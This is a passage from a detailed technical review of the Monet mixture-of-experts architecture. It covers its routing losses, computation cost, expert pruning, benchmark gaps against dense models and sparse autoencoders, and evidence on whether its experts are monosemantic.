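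The figure of 32 is an average, so one token may activate many more pieces than another. This suits a model in which some tokens need more pieces than others, as "County" and "of" seem to differ. At the default setting, a head would activate about 1,000 experts on a typical token, so most of the experts in the repository's example must have scores too small to count.

During training, the layer also keeps running estimates of the mean and standard deviation. After training, it uses these estimates, so the routing of a sentence doesn't depend on the other text in the batch. Park and colleagues say the method shortens training without hurting performance, but they give no figures for either.

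### Every piece runs on every token

In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router decides which experts run. In Monet, all 1,024 pieces run on every token, and the scores of zero cancel most of the results afterwards. The usual way of sharing out the work is to send each token to the device that holds its experts, which Park and colleagues consider impractical with 262,144 composed experts. With zeros filled in for the missing scores, the calculation has the same shape for every token, which is what allows an HD layer to use the reordered sums given earlier. One HD layer of the 1.4B model then needs these multiplications per token:

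| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Hidden values of all 512 input pieces | 16,777,216 |
| Mixing the hidden values within each head | 65,536 |
| Spreading the mixtures over the output pieces | 65,536 |
| Applying all 512 output matrices | 16,777,216 |
| Weighting the output biases | 1,048,576 |

Running each of the 262,144 composed experts separately would take about 17.2 billion multiplications, roughly 500 times as many as the layer performs with the reordering. The reordering is therefore essential, but it only reduces the number to that of an ordinary feed-forward layer of the same size. Running just the 102 experts counted for "County", one after another, would take 6.7 million multiplications, a fifth of what the layer performs.

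### Even use and confident choices

Two extra terms in the training objective shape the routing. With $H$ heads, $\sqrt N = 512$ pieces per set, and hats marking scores that include the zeros, they are

$$L_{\text{unif}} = -\frac{1}{2H\sqrt N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{i} \log \hat g^1_{hi} + \sum_{j}\log \hat g^2_{hj}\Big),$$

$$L_{\text{amb}} = \frac{1}{2H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\big(1-\max_i g^1_{hi}\big) + \big(1-\max_j g^2_{hj}\big)\Big].$$

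Training minimises $L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda L_{\text{unif}} + \lambda L_{\text{amb}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss. The uniformity loss $L_{\text{unif}}$ pushes the model to use all pieces equally, and reaches its minimum of $\ln 512 \approx 6.238$ when every piece scores 1/512. The ambiguity loss $L_{\text{amb}}$ pushes each head to put all its weight on one piece per set, and reaches zero when every head does so.

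The uniformity formula can't be right if it is applied to a single token, because most pieces score exactly zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The two losses would also push the same scores in opposite directions. Both problems largely disappear if training first averages the scores over many tokens, because a piece that is idle on one token can be active on another. The released model code doesn't show whether training does this, because it has a placeholder for an auxiliary loss but never computes one.

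The reported loss values show that Park and colleagues averaged scores to some extent before calculating the uniformity loss. In the run with $\lambda = 0.001$, the highest score in each set averaged 0.503. Without prior averaging, the lowest possible uniformity loss would then be 6.92, reached when a head gives 0.503 to one piece and divides the rest evenly among the other 511. The reported loss is lower, at 6.280.

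To see how much the weight $\lambda$ matters, the researchers trained the 1.4B model with four settings. The last column is the average score on eight benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt:

| $\lambda$ | Uniformity loss | Ambiguity loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

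Park and colleagues write that without the uniformity loss the model over-uses certain experts, but the effect looks modest. If the use of pieces followed a log-normal distribution, a loss of 6.433 would mean that a typical piece was over- or under-used by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 1.3 at $\lambda = 0.001$. The ambiguity loss changed more, with the average highest score rising from 0.389 without the extra losses to 0.740 at the largest weight.

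The researchers chose a shared weight of 0.001 for both losses because it had the best average score. But the four scores, one per setting, are within 0.008 of each other, so they mostly show that the choice hardly affects benchmarks. The comparison doesn't measure how specialised the experts become, which is what the losses were meant to improve. It also can't separate the effects of the two losses, because their weights were always changed together.

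Using experts evenly is in tension with making them monosemantic. Some concepts are much more common than others, as far more tokens relate to dates than to cartilage. If each expert represented one concept, some experts should therefore be active far more often than others. A loss that rewards even use instead favors spreading common concepts over several experts and putting several rare ones in the same expert.

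Monet softens this pressure because the loss applies to pieces, not pairs. If each set has two pieces, and expert (1, 1) is active on half of all tokens and expert (2, 2) on the other half, every piece is used half of the time. The loss is then at its minimum, although experts (1, 2) and (2, 1) are never active. A piece can also belong to one expert for a common concept and many experts for rare ones. The loss still puts pressure on the pieces, though.

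Ordinary mixtures of experts have a practical reason to accept this, since an overloaded expert slows down the whole layer. Monet runs every piece anyway, so uneven use doesn't slow it down, but some pieces could still get too little training. A weaker loss that penalised only very rare use might be enough to prevent that, and would leave more room for concepts that occur at different frequencies.

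### Training, and one set of scores for four layers

Park and colleagues trained models of three sizes, 850M, 1.4B and 4.1B parameters, each in both variants. The largest has 32 layers, a width of 3,072 and 12 routing heads per layer. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content, in batches of 2 million tokens, which makes about 50,000 updates. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda$ was 0.001 throughout. For comparison, they also trained dense models with the LLaMA architecture on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu data.

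A code model, CodeMonet, was instead trained on 100 billion tokens of program code in about 86 languages. The researchers made the chat and image-reading versions by training the 1.4B model further on a single graphics card. For both versions, they froze the routers' weights during this training. A token could still be sent to different experts than before, because the token vectors that the routers take as input may change.

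Routers are expensive, so only one layer in four has them. That layer computes the scores after its attention step, and the next three reuse them. The researchers compared this arrangement with routers in every layer and with the dense model:

| Model | Parameters | Trillion operations for 2 million tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.345 billion | 6,226 | 0.518 |
| Monet, routing shared by four layers | 1.465 billion | 6,745 | 0.510 |
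| Monet, routers in every layer | 1.767 billion | 8,018 | 0.511 |

The operation counts are for a forward pass, in which the model processes the tokens without updating any weights. Giving every layer its own routers adds 302 million parameters and 19% more computation, and raises the average score by 0.001. Sharing routers between layers is clearly better by this measure. But as with the loss weights, the comparison leaves out interpretability, and experts may be harder to interpret in a layer that reuses routing scores from an earlier layer.

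Because the four layers in a group share their routing, each expert number refers to four experts, one per layer. Expert 73,329 of the second routing group, which Park and colleagues associate with U.S. states, is four experts with separate weights that are always active together and with the same score. The 24 layers of the 1.4B model contain about 6.3 million composed experts, but the routers can score them only in groups of four, of which there are 1.6 million. Pruning by expert number therefore removes all four experts in a group.

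### Could a sparse layer be cheaper?

Even with shared routing, Monet needs 8% more computation than the dense model. About four fifths of the difference comes from the routers, and most of the rest from the output biases. This is a serious objection to the design, because developers normally accept the complications of a mixture of experts to get more parameters for the same computation. Monet offers neither extra capacity nor a saving in computation, so its interpretability has to justify the added computation and complexity.

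One proposed remedy is to compute only the pieces that a token needs, using a method that *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced for ordinary mixtures of experts. Earlier systems ran all experts in parallel and required each to receive the same number of tokens. When too many tokens were routed to one expert, these systems dropped the surplus or padded the other experts' batches with zeros. MegaBlocks sorts the tokens by expert and treats the whole layer as one large, mostly empty matrix. It divides this matrix into blocks of 128 tokens by 128 hidden neurons and skips the empty blocks. Experts can then process very different numbers of tokens, which would be useful when some concepts occur more often than others. Training was up to 40% faster than with the best existing system for such models.

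The difficulty is that Monet's pieces are small. Gale and colleagues could use blocks of 128 by 128 because experts usually have between 1,024 and 8,192 hidden neurons. A piece in the 1.4B model has 16 in HD and eight in VD, so it fills only an eighth or a sixteenth of a block's width. If eight HD pieces share a block, the layer has to calculate all eight whenever one of them is active. For a token that uses 200 of the 512 pieces, scattered at random, only about 2% of these groups would be entirely idle. Smaller blocks would let the layer skip more pieces, but in Gale and colleagues' matrix multiplication tests, 128-by-128 blocks were consistently as fast as any other size or faster.

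The number of active pieces also limits the saving. If each of eight heads selects 32 pieces and none overlap, a token uses 256 of the 512 pieces in a set, so even a perfect implementation could skip only half. A worthwhile speed-up would probably require fewer pieces per head, or a rule that ignores very small scores. The remedy is proposed without measurements, so it is unclear whether it would be faster than the dense calculation. Software for small experts has since improved. *SonicMoE* (2025) presents faster programs for running them and a method that reduces memory use as experts become finer, but both are for conventional experts that don't share weights.

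### Switching off one expert

The efficient form, which reorders the sums, requires each expert's score to be the product of its two pieces' scores, and pruning breaks this. In the first example, setting the score of expert (2, 1) to zero leaves the others at 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. No set of piece scores can produce these values, because expert (2, 1) scores zero only if one of its two pieces does, and that would switch off another expert too.

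Pruning therefore requires multiplying out all 262,144 scores, setting some to zero and using the full table. This table is 256 times as large as the 1,024 numbers a head normally needs per token for routing. For a text of 2,048 tokens and all eight heads, the table takes up 8.6 gigabytes per routing group at two bytes per number, or about 1.1 gigabytes if the program adds up the heads first. In HD, mixing the hidden values with the summed table takes 4.2 million multiplications per token and layer, compared with 131,072 in the efficient form. That is still much less than the 33.6 million for the weight matrices, so memory is the bigger problem.

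One of Monet's authors acknowledged in correspondence that pruning works this way and needs more memory and computation than normal use. The author called this a current limitation. The team was working on a program for graphics cards that would avoid writing out the table.

One can remove a single expert more simply by running the layer efficiently and then subtracting that expert's score times its output. This works because the layer's output is a weighted sum, and it gives the same result provided nothing rescales the other scores. Removing thousands of experts this way requires more corrections, but only for the removed experts that are active on the current token.

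Another suggestion is to train Monet with one piece per set in every head. Each head would then have a single active expert, which one could remove or replace without affecting any other pair. But Monet's softmax runs only over the pieces that the router has kept, so with one piece left the score is always 1. The prediction loss would then give the router no signal about which piece to choose, and the router would need another training method. These methods only determine which outputs the layer leaves out, not whether the knowledge itself is gone.

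### Attention sinks

Some experts may be hard to remove safely because they do something other than represent a concept. In most transformers, attention puts a lot of weight on a few tokens that carry little meaning, often the first one in the text. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head can put its weight on these "attention sinks" when no other token is relevant. The residual stream also tends to have extremely large values at those tokens.

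In ordinary mixtures of experts, very few experts produce these values. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found three among the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, as reported in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. Pruning all three raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86 and lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 90% to 42%, while pruning random experts made almost no difference. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink tokens consistently get high scores for such experts, even in models trained with a loss that encourages balanced use of experts.

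The developer who distilled a Monet model into a PEER model reports that neither design handles attention sinks particularly well, but gives no figures. In Monet's case, shared pieces may be part of the reason. An output piece that writes extremely large values for one input piece is also used with 511 others, for which such values could be harmful. But PEER's experts don't share weights, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

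The developer's workaround is to add a small ordinary feed-forward layer next to the experts, with 128 hidden neurons and the same weights in every layer of the model. This works well but makes the model somewhat less interpretable, because anything the added layer learns is outside the experts. The added layer is kept small to limit how much it learns in their place. A pool of four to sixteen always-active experts per layer also helped, but less.

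## Benchmark scores against dense models and sparse autoencoders

A model that works through a few small experts at a time may predict text less well than a dense one. To measure this cost, Park and colleagues tested Monet and their LLaMA-style dense models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions from 57 subjects, ARC of school science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The other five (WinoGrande, PIQA, SIQA, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA) mostly test common sense. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a five-shot prompt puts five solved examples in front of it. The average shares of correct answers were:

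| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense, zero-shot | VD, zero-shot | HD, zero-shot | Dense, five-shot | VD, five-shot | HD, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.446 | 0.492 | 0.485 | 0.466 |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.463 | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.503 | 0.567 | 0.550 | 0.535 |

Guessing would average about 0.32, since the questions offer between two and five answers.

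VD trails the dense model on every average, by 0.006 to 0.017, and HD trails by 0.017 to 0.032, even though Monet has 8 to 10% more parameters in each pair. Across eight benchmarks, three sizes and two kinds of prompt, VD beats the dense model in eight of 48 comparisons and ties in two. Its largest lead is 0.026 on OpenBookQA, or 13 of that benchmark's 500 questions. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, the dense model leads in all six comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.026.

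### Is "competitive" the right word?

Park and colleagues call Monet's performance competitive with that of dense models. They trained one model per size and variant, so some of the gap could be luck. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) gives an idea of how much luck matters at this scale. Javat and Kazakov compared their own design with an ordinary mixture of experts, training models with about 1.4 billion parameters three times each with different random seeds. The 95% interval for the difference in average benchmark score ran from −1.66 to +1.35 percentage points in one model family and from −0.14 to +0.04 in the other. This is only a rough guide to Monet, because Javat and Kazakov started from existing models and averaged four benchmarks instead of eight. But it suggests that a single gap of 0.6 points, like VD's at the middle size,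 doesn't mean much. It means more that all six Monet models trail their dense counterparts with both kinds of prompt.

If we interpolate between the dense models on a logarithmic scale of size, the 4.1B VD model performs like a dense model with 2.6 to 2.9 billion parameters, about a third fewer than it has. HD does worse. The 1.4B HD model has the same zero-shot average as the 770-million-parameter dense model and a slightly lower five-shot average. Calling VD "competitive" is defensible, if a little generous, but the word would be hard to defend for HD.

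It is less clear whether the gap grows with size. VD's zero-shot gap is 0.010, 0.006 and 0.009 from the smallest model to the largest, which shows no trend. The five-shot gap is 0.007, 0.008 and 0.017. About a third of the 0.017 comes from CommonsenseQA, where VD scored 0.525 and the dense model 0.574, but without this benchmark the gap would still be widest at the largest size, at 0.012. The amount of training may also affect the gap. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 118 per parameter for the smallest Monet and only 24 for the largest. If experts need more data than a dense layer to become useful, longer training would narrow the gap.

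Park and colleagues also conclude that the scaling laws of dense models apply to Monet. Larger Monet models do score better in their results, but three sizes trained on the same amount of data can't establish a scaling law. They report only benchmark accuracy. Perplexity on held-out text would help, since it averages over far more predictions than a benchmark has questions.

### Running Gemma through sparse autoencoders

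The main alternative to Monet is to train SAEs on a finished model. The researchers also measured how splicing such SAEs into a model affects its benchmark scores. Splicing means replacing an activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model on the result. The researchers used Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model trained on 2 trillion tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of it.

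Park and colleagues spliced SAEs with about 65,000 features each into Gemma. Its zero-shot average fell from 0.571 to 0.473 with SAEs on the outputs of the feed-forward layers, and to 0.337 with SAEs on the residual stream. Guessing scores 0.32, so Gemma lost about 39% of its margin over guessing in the first case and 92% in the second. The largest VD model's zero-shot margin is only about 4% smaller than that of its dense counterpart. With SAEs on its feed-forward outputs, Gemma scored slightly below the 1.4B VD model, which was trained on a twentieth as many tokens.

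The paper doesn't specify how many layers the researchers replaced at once, but the size of the drop suggests all 26. In the experiment on removing academic subjects, Gemma lost about 4 points on MMLU before they suppressed any feature. That experiment used wider SAEs, which Lieberum and colleagues had released for only one layer of this model. Here, Gemma lost 11 points with SAEs on the feed-forward outputs and 18 with SAEs on the residual stream.

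### How the errors build up

Let $e^l$ be the error that an SAE makes in reconstructing the feed-forward output of layer $l$. With an SAE in each of $L$ layers, the final residual stream is

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^l + f^l + e^l\right).$$

The errors therefore add up. The sum of 26 errors of equal length is about five times as long as one error if their directions are unrelated, and 26 times as long if they all point the same way. After the first replacement, every later layer computes $a^l$ and $f^l$ from an altered stream, so these terms change too. Later SAEs then receive vectors unlike the ones they trained on, which probably makes their own errors larger.

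SAEs on the residual stream harm the model's predictions more than SAEs on a layer's output because they replace the whole running sum. Lieberum and colleagues point out that one layer's output is usually only a small part of the stream. If the output is a tenth as long as the stream, a 30% error in the output is a 3% error in the stream, whereas a 30% error in reconstructing the stream remains 30%. Their measurements fit this explanation. SAEs at the two locations left roughly the same share of the variance unexplained, but those on the residual stream consistently raised the model's prediction loss more.

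The token that marks the start of each text may also have lowered the score of 0.337, possibly by a lot. It is often an attention sink with extremely large values, so reconstructing it poorly could disturb attention throughout the text. Lieberum and colleagues excluded this token when they trained and evaluated their SAEs, but the Monet paper doesn't specify whether the researchers also left it out of the reconstruction.

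### Using an autoencoder without its errors

A more basic objection is that people seldom run a whole model through SAEs. Google's *Gemma Scope* page describes the toolkit as a way to examine individual layers. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs from a subset of layers for finding features to steer a model with. Someone who only reads the features doesn't change the model or its benchmark scores.

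Even editing a feature doesn't require accepting the reconstruction error. Let $\hat x$ be the reconstruction of an activation vector $x$, and let $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$ be the part that the SAE misses. To change feature $i$ from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, one can edit the reconstruction and then add the missing part back:

$$x' = \hat x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i + \varepsilon = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that the SAE associates with the feature. Switching off a feature with activation 3 subtracts $3d_i$ and leaves the rest of $x$ as it was. If no feature changes, $x'$ equals $x$ and the model loses nothing.

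Gemma's drop to 0.473 is irrelevant for this kind of use, but it matters for removing knowledge, because anything the SAE fails to capture about a subject stays in the model as part of $\varepsilon$. Letting only the listed features through means leaving out $\varepsilon$ and accepting the loss in quality. Monet's feed-forward layers don't require this choice, because they add only the experts' outputs to the residual stream.

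Monet doesn't divide attention into experts, so the SAEs on feed-forward outputs are a fairer comparison than those on the residual stream, which also reconstruct what attention has added. Transcoders would be fairer still, because they replace the feed-forward layer's computation, as Monet does. A transcoder takes the layer's input and learns to produce its output from a few active features. Lieberum and colleagues had released a set for Gemma 2 2B, but the Monet paper doesn't include them in its comparison.

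The result also depends on how sparse the SAEs are. Lieberum and colleagues released several for each layer, and those with more active features reconstruct more accurately. The Monet paper doesn't identify which ones it used. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that allowing more active features in SAEs for Gemma 3 1B improved performance with no significant effect on how interpretable the features were. Less sparse SAEs might therefore have improved Gemma's score with little loss of interpretability.

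McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of their SAEs end to end, which means training them partly on how they affect the model's predictions. Apart from the penalty that keeps features sparse, ordinary SAE training minimises the squared reconstruction error, MSE, which treats an error that changes the next word no differently from a harmless one of the same size. The fine-tuning objective is

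$$L = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta},$$

where KL measures how far the model's predictions with the SAE in place differ from its original ones. The factor $\alpha$ continually rescales KL to the size of MSE, so $\beta = 1$ gives the two equal weight. This addresses the weakness that the Monet comparison exposes, but the paper doesn't report how much accuracy it recovers. To work in all layers at once, the SAEs would probably need fine-tuning together, so that each could adapt to the errors of the others.

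In the discussion under *Interpretable by Construction*, the commenter who gave the example of "dog", "cat" and "bird" warns against training SAEs from scratch on next-token prediction alone, because the SAE could keep lowering its loss by giving meanings to combinations of features. This would bring superposition back in another form. The commenter suggests a fixed target instead, such as a larger model's predictions. The same concern applies to Monet, whose experts learn mainly from next-token prediction.

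### How small these models are

The largest released checkpoint that Park and colleagues list has 4.1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is very little by present standards and was already little in 2024. OLMoE, an open mixture of experts from that year, has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them per token. In Park and colleagues' tests, its average zero-shot score was 0.502 after 100 billion tokens and 0.571 after 5 trillion. That gain of 0.069 is several times the gap between Monet and the dense models. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the full OLMoE run took about 16 times as much computation as the largest Monet run.

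Related experiments are no larger. Javat and Kazakov's models trained on about 30 billion tokens and have only 16 routed experts per layer, which don't need to represent concepts. The models in *Interpretable by Construction* have fewer than a billion parameters and trained for less than a day on one or two graphics cards. Their developer thinks the early trends look promising but wants to see the approach work with at least 8 billion parameters before trusting that it will scale to hundreds of billions.

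## What individual experts respond to

To see whether an expert stands for one concept, which benchmark scores can't show, Park and colleagues ran their models on web pages or program code and recorded the routing scores. For a chosen expert, they listed the highest-scoring tokens, each with a few words of surrounding text, and gave the list a name such as "U.S. States".

According to the paper, the scores, given as percentages, come from a single head. A single head can't give more than 100%, but one expert reaches 104%, so at least some scores must be sums over heads. The total weight per token is 8, so a summed score of 80% is a tenth of the layer's total, which is a lot for one of 262,144 experts. A list also can't separate what the four experts behind each number do.

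### Experts with a recognisable subject

Expert 73,329, which responds to the names of US states, is one of the best examples. Its ten highest-scoring tokens, all between 75% and 82%, come from the names of South Dakota, Iowa, Virginia, New York, Nevada, Colorado and New Mexico. They include "ota", "owa", "Va", "York", "Mexico" and an "O" from "COLORADO", and no single string of letters would pick them all out.

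Expert 54,136 responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian" and "Bayes". The model processes text from left to right, so "esian" isn't available when the router scores "Bay". The model has to rely on earlier words, such as "order statistics, and", to predict that a statistical term is coming.

Park and colleagues contrast this expert with number 48,936 from the same routing group, which they call "Bay Areas". It responds to "Bay" as a place, as in the San Francisco Bay Area, but only three of its ten top tokens are "Bay". The other seven are "Water", in names such as the San Diego County Water Authority and the Portland Water Bureau, including one from El Paso, a desert city. The contrast with "Bayesian" holds, but "American regional authorities and places" would describe the list better than "Bay Areas".

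The list for expert 147,040, "Chemical Compounds", contains parts of HClO, SO2, CaSO4 and CCl4. It also contains the "F" of "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be products or mixtures under test, and the "R" of a placeholder in a general formula. The list would fit an expert for letters in formula-like codes about as well as one for compounds. In the 4.1B model, expert 81,396, "Electromagnetism", is active on the ends of "Maxwell" and "Einstein", with scores of up to 95%.

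The paper's main code example is expert 52,338 of CodeMonet, which it associates with strings (text that a program handles) in several programming languages. Of the nine tokens shown for this expert, five are characters inside search patterns such as `a-zA-Z`, three come from names containing "String", and one is an "&" in a line about an analogue clock. The highest score is only 36%. Some of CodeMonet's other experts show much clearer patterns. Expert 14,661 responds to the end of a quoted text just before Python code calls a function on it, and expert 77,636 responds to "Attribute" and "attr" with scores of 95 to 98%. The paper lists expert 77,636 under JavaScript, though several of its snippets look like Java.

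VisionMonet, the version that also takes images, receives a picture as 196 vectors, one for each patch. The researchers listed both the text and the pictures on which an expert scored highest. Expert 189,891 responds to green and expert 184,117 to purple. A patch of a photograph has no spelling, so an expert that responds to both the word and the colour must be using something else they share. That could be a concept of green. It could also be a by-product of the training, which teaches the model to turn patches into vectors that a language model can use, so the vector for a green patch may simply have come to resemble the one for the word "green". The text examples are rather literal. Those for green include a greenhouse frog and the green of a golf course, and those for black include "blackmail".

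The aviation expert, 250,250, is harder to explain by vocabulary. Its top tokens include "in", "over", "from" and the zeros of "30,000 feet", in sentences about crashes and flights. Tokens like these appear in almost any text, so the expert must be responding to the context. Some of its top tokens come from text on other subjects, such as a northern lake and plumes of methane.

### Lists that look like word fragments

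The appendix shows two experts each for biology, economics, mathematics and psychology. Three of them don't look much like experts on their subject:

| Expert | Name in the paper | The 19 tokens listed |
|---|---|---|
| 168,250 | Biology | 9 are "tort" or "ort" (tortoise, tortoiseshell, tortured, tortilla), 5 come from passages about species or extinction, 3 are "ut" or "cout" (suture, couture), 2 are "agricult" |
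| 101,512 | Economics | 13 are "Ob" (Obama, Obamacare), 5 are "Ins" (Insider, Insuring, Inspector, Insulate), 1 is "best" (bestie) |
| 283 | Math | 12 are "mill" (million, millimetre, milligram), 4 are "cent" (centimetre), 3 are "graph" (graphic) |

The model reads from left to right, which accounts for part of this. All five "Ins" tokens start a new document, so the model has little context for predicting whether "Insider" or "Insulate" is coming. A "mill" after a number might become "million" or "millimetres", and 16 of the 19 tokens in the math list belong to words for quantities. But reading order can't explain why "Ins" shares an expert with Obama, or "graphic" with centimetres.

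The biology expert seems to respond to both endangered species and words that begin with "tort". Tortoises may be the connection, since an expert for threatened animals might be active on "tort" because "oise" could follow. If so, the expert has one subject, and its activation on unrelated "tort" words is a mistake. The list isn't enough to tell whether this explanation is right.

An expert like this might instead always do the same thing, such as complete a word that starts with "tort", even though its list looks incoherent. To check, one could multiply the expert's output by the matrix that converts the final token vector into predictions, a technique known as the logit lens. If the output raised the probability of "oise", "illa" and "ured", the expert could fairly be described as completing words.

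The other biology, economics and math experts have coherent lists, which cover plants and animals, sums of money, and statistics respectively. In the statistics list, 14 of the 19 tokens come from the name of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so it has little to do with mathematics. The subject names presumably come from comparing how much weight an expert gets on exam questions from different fields. An expert that responds to tortillas can still get more weight on biology questions than on others.

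In all three subjects, the coherent list comes from an expert in the second of the six routing groups, and the fragmentary list comes from one in the fourth or fifth. Three pairs are too few to conclude that deeper experts are less coherent, and the "Bayesian" expert is also in the fourth group.

### Asking the model to describe its experts

Park and colleagues also had the 1.4B chat model explain its own experts. They took a prompt that asks for the meaning of a word and replaced the word with the average vector of the tokens that activate an expert. The model then completed the definition.

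For expert 232,717, all eight listed tokens are "age", the last part of "cartilage". None of the four printed definitions contains the word "cartilage", although the paper presents the result as the model explaining this expert as cartilage. Two definitions describe a thin protective membrane, and a third describes a thin, often gelatinous substance that supports cells. The closest describes a tough, fibrous, elastic substance but places it in the outer layer of cells in animals, plants and fungi. The model did identify the topic as tissue, which "age" alone would hardly suggest, so the averaged vectors must have carried some context. It did better with expert 51, "Expertise", whose first definition is a person with a particular skill or talent, though another is a member of a group recognised by law.

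The method describes the average token that the router sends to an expert. The expert's weights never enter the prompt, so even a perfect definition would not show what the expert does with that token.

### How much a short list can show

The paper and its appendices show 40 experts from five models. The 1.4B model alone has 1,572,864 expert numbers. The researchers don't explain how they picked the 40, and they report no random sample or interpretability score. They acknowledge that the self-explanations are only qualitative and list quantitative evaluation as an open question.

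A list of top tokens also shows only a small part of what an expert responds to. In the repository's example, about 55 experts per token pass the threshold of 0.01. If that is typical, an average expert passes it on roughly 210 tokens in every million, and a list shows between eight and two dozen of them. The lower-ranked tokens could be about something else. The list also doesn't show what the expert misses. Expert 73,329 could fail to respond to half of all mentions of Texas and still have the same top ten tokens.

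A random sample of 400 experts would be enough to estimate the share that a judge finds coherent to within about five percentage points. In a study of a smaller model, *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), language models rated 2,041 of 2,048 experts from lists of ten characteristic tokens, without being told which of two designs each expert came from. When the researchers used lists of 50 tokens for a sample of experts from other training runs, the judges no longer agreed on which design was better. The judges also tended to rate experts higher when a few tokens made up most of their input, which would favour an expert whose only input is "Statistics".

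*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual way of scoring such units automatically. One language model writes a description of the unit from examples, then a model uses that description to predict where the unit is active. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. A newer version checks only whether the description fits a given text, which makes scoring about 150 times cheaper. A small research group could then score a random sample of Monet experts.

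### Stronger tests on other mixtures of experts

The tests described from here on used mixture-of-experts models other than Monet, usually with far fewer and larger experts, so they can only suggest what one might find in Monet.

The probing experiment in *The Expert Strikes Back* covers 58 concepts from four categories: parts of speech, LaTeX (a typesetting language), program code and ordinary text. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They then tested how many neurons a simple classifier needs to recognise it:

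1. For each hidden neuron $j$, they computed how far its average activation differs between tokens with and without the concept.
2. They kept the $k$ neurons with the largest difference, for $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64.
3. They trained a classifier on those neurons with three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest.
4. They repeated this for every layer, and for every expert in mixtures of experts, and reported the best result for each concept.

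The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that have the concept with the share of tokens with the concept that get flagged. If one neuron stands for the concept, the score should already be high at $k = 1$. It often was in mixtures of experts, but not in dense models. OLMoE did clearly better than a related dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was smallest for Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, and larger for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

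However, the comparison favours mixtures of experts in two ways. First, it uses the best expert, and OLMoE has 1,024 to choose from across its 16 layers, while a dense model has only one candidate per layer. Second, the researchers tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. In OLMoE that is an eighth of the tokens on average, or about 625 of 5,000, and these may no longer be balanced between tokens with and without the concept. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that always predicts it reaches an F1 of 0.95. Some of the neurons' apparent clarity may therefore come from the router.

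This might not be a drawback for Monet, since its claim is about routing. The same method could take routing scores as input instead of neurons. With $k = 1$, it would measure how well a single expert's score predicts that a token belongs to a US state, counting both the states the expert misses and the other words it responds to. I know of no more direct test of whether an expert stands for one concept.

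*The Expert Strikes Back* also labels whole experts. To find typical texts for each expert, the researchers ranked texts by the routing score times the length of the expert's output vector, because an expert can have a high routing score but a small output. This is true of Monet too. In the toy table of composed experts, those with input piece 4 output zero however much weight the router gives them. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from 20 texts, and another used the label to distinguish ten texts that activated the expert from ten that activated other experts. Most experts scored above 0.8, which is good but far from perfect, since answering yes every time would score 0.67.

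The labels often describe small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or continuing chemical names after "-amine". This makes it more plausible that Monet's "tort" expert completes words. To check the labels, the researchers took 30 experts from OLMoE and had a language model write 20 new test sentences for each, using only its label. The expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. The router didn't select it in 80% of cases when the sentence was written for another expert.

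### Can a label be right and the expert still have many subjects?

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a less favourable conclusion, partly on the same model. They used the features of a sparse autoencoder to predict which expert the router would choose, took the 20 features that mattered most for each expert, and sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with one for an expert with a single subject and about 16.6 for random assignment. By this measure, the experts are roughly a third of the way from random assignment to a single subject.

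The two studies may differ because they chose their examples differently. *The Expert Strikes Back* labels experts based on the texts where they contribute most, while Lasy and colleagues looked for whatever predicts the router's choice. An expert could respond to one clear subject at its highest activations and to several others at lower ones. If so, lists of top tokens would make Monet's experts look more monosemantic than they are.

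Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why an expert would collect unrelated subjects. Subjects that rarely occur together interfere little when they share weights. Also, a loss that rewards even use of experts spreads a document's tokens over many experts, even though most of those tokens concern one subject. A model with 262,144 experts may have enough room to keep subjects separate. But Monet's loss for even use applies to 512 pieces per set, and web text surely contains more than 512 fine-grained subjects, so the pieces could be as mixed as the experts in OLMoE even where a pair of them responds to one specific subject. Running the same analysis on pieces and on pairs would test this.

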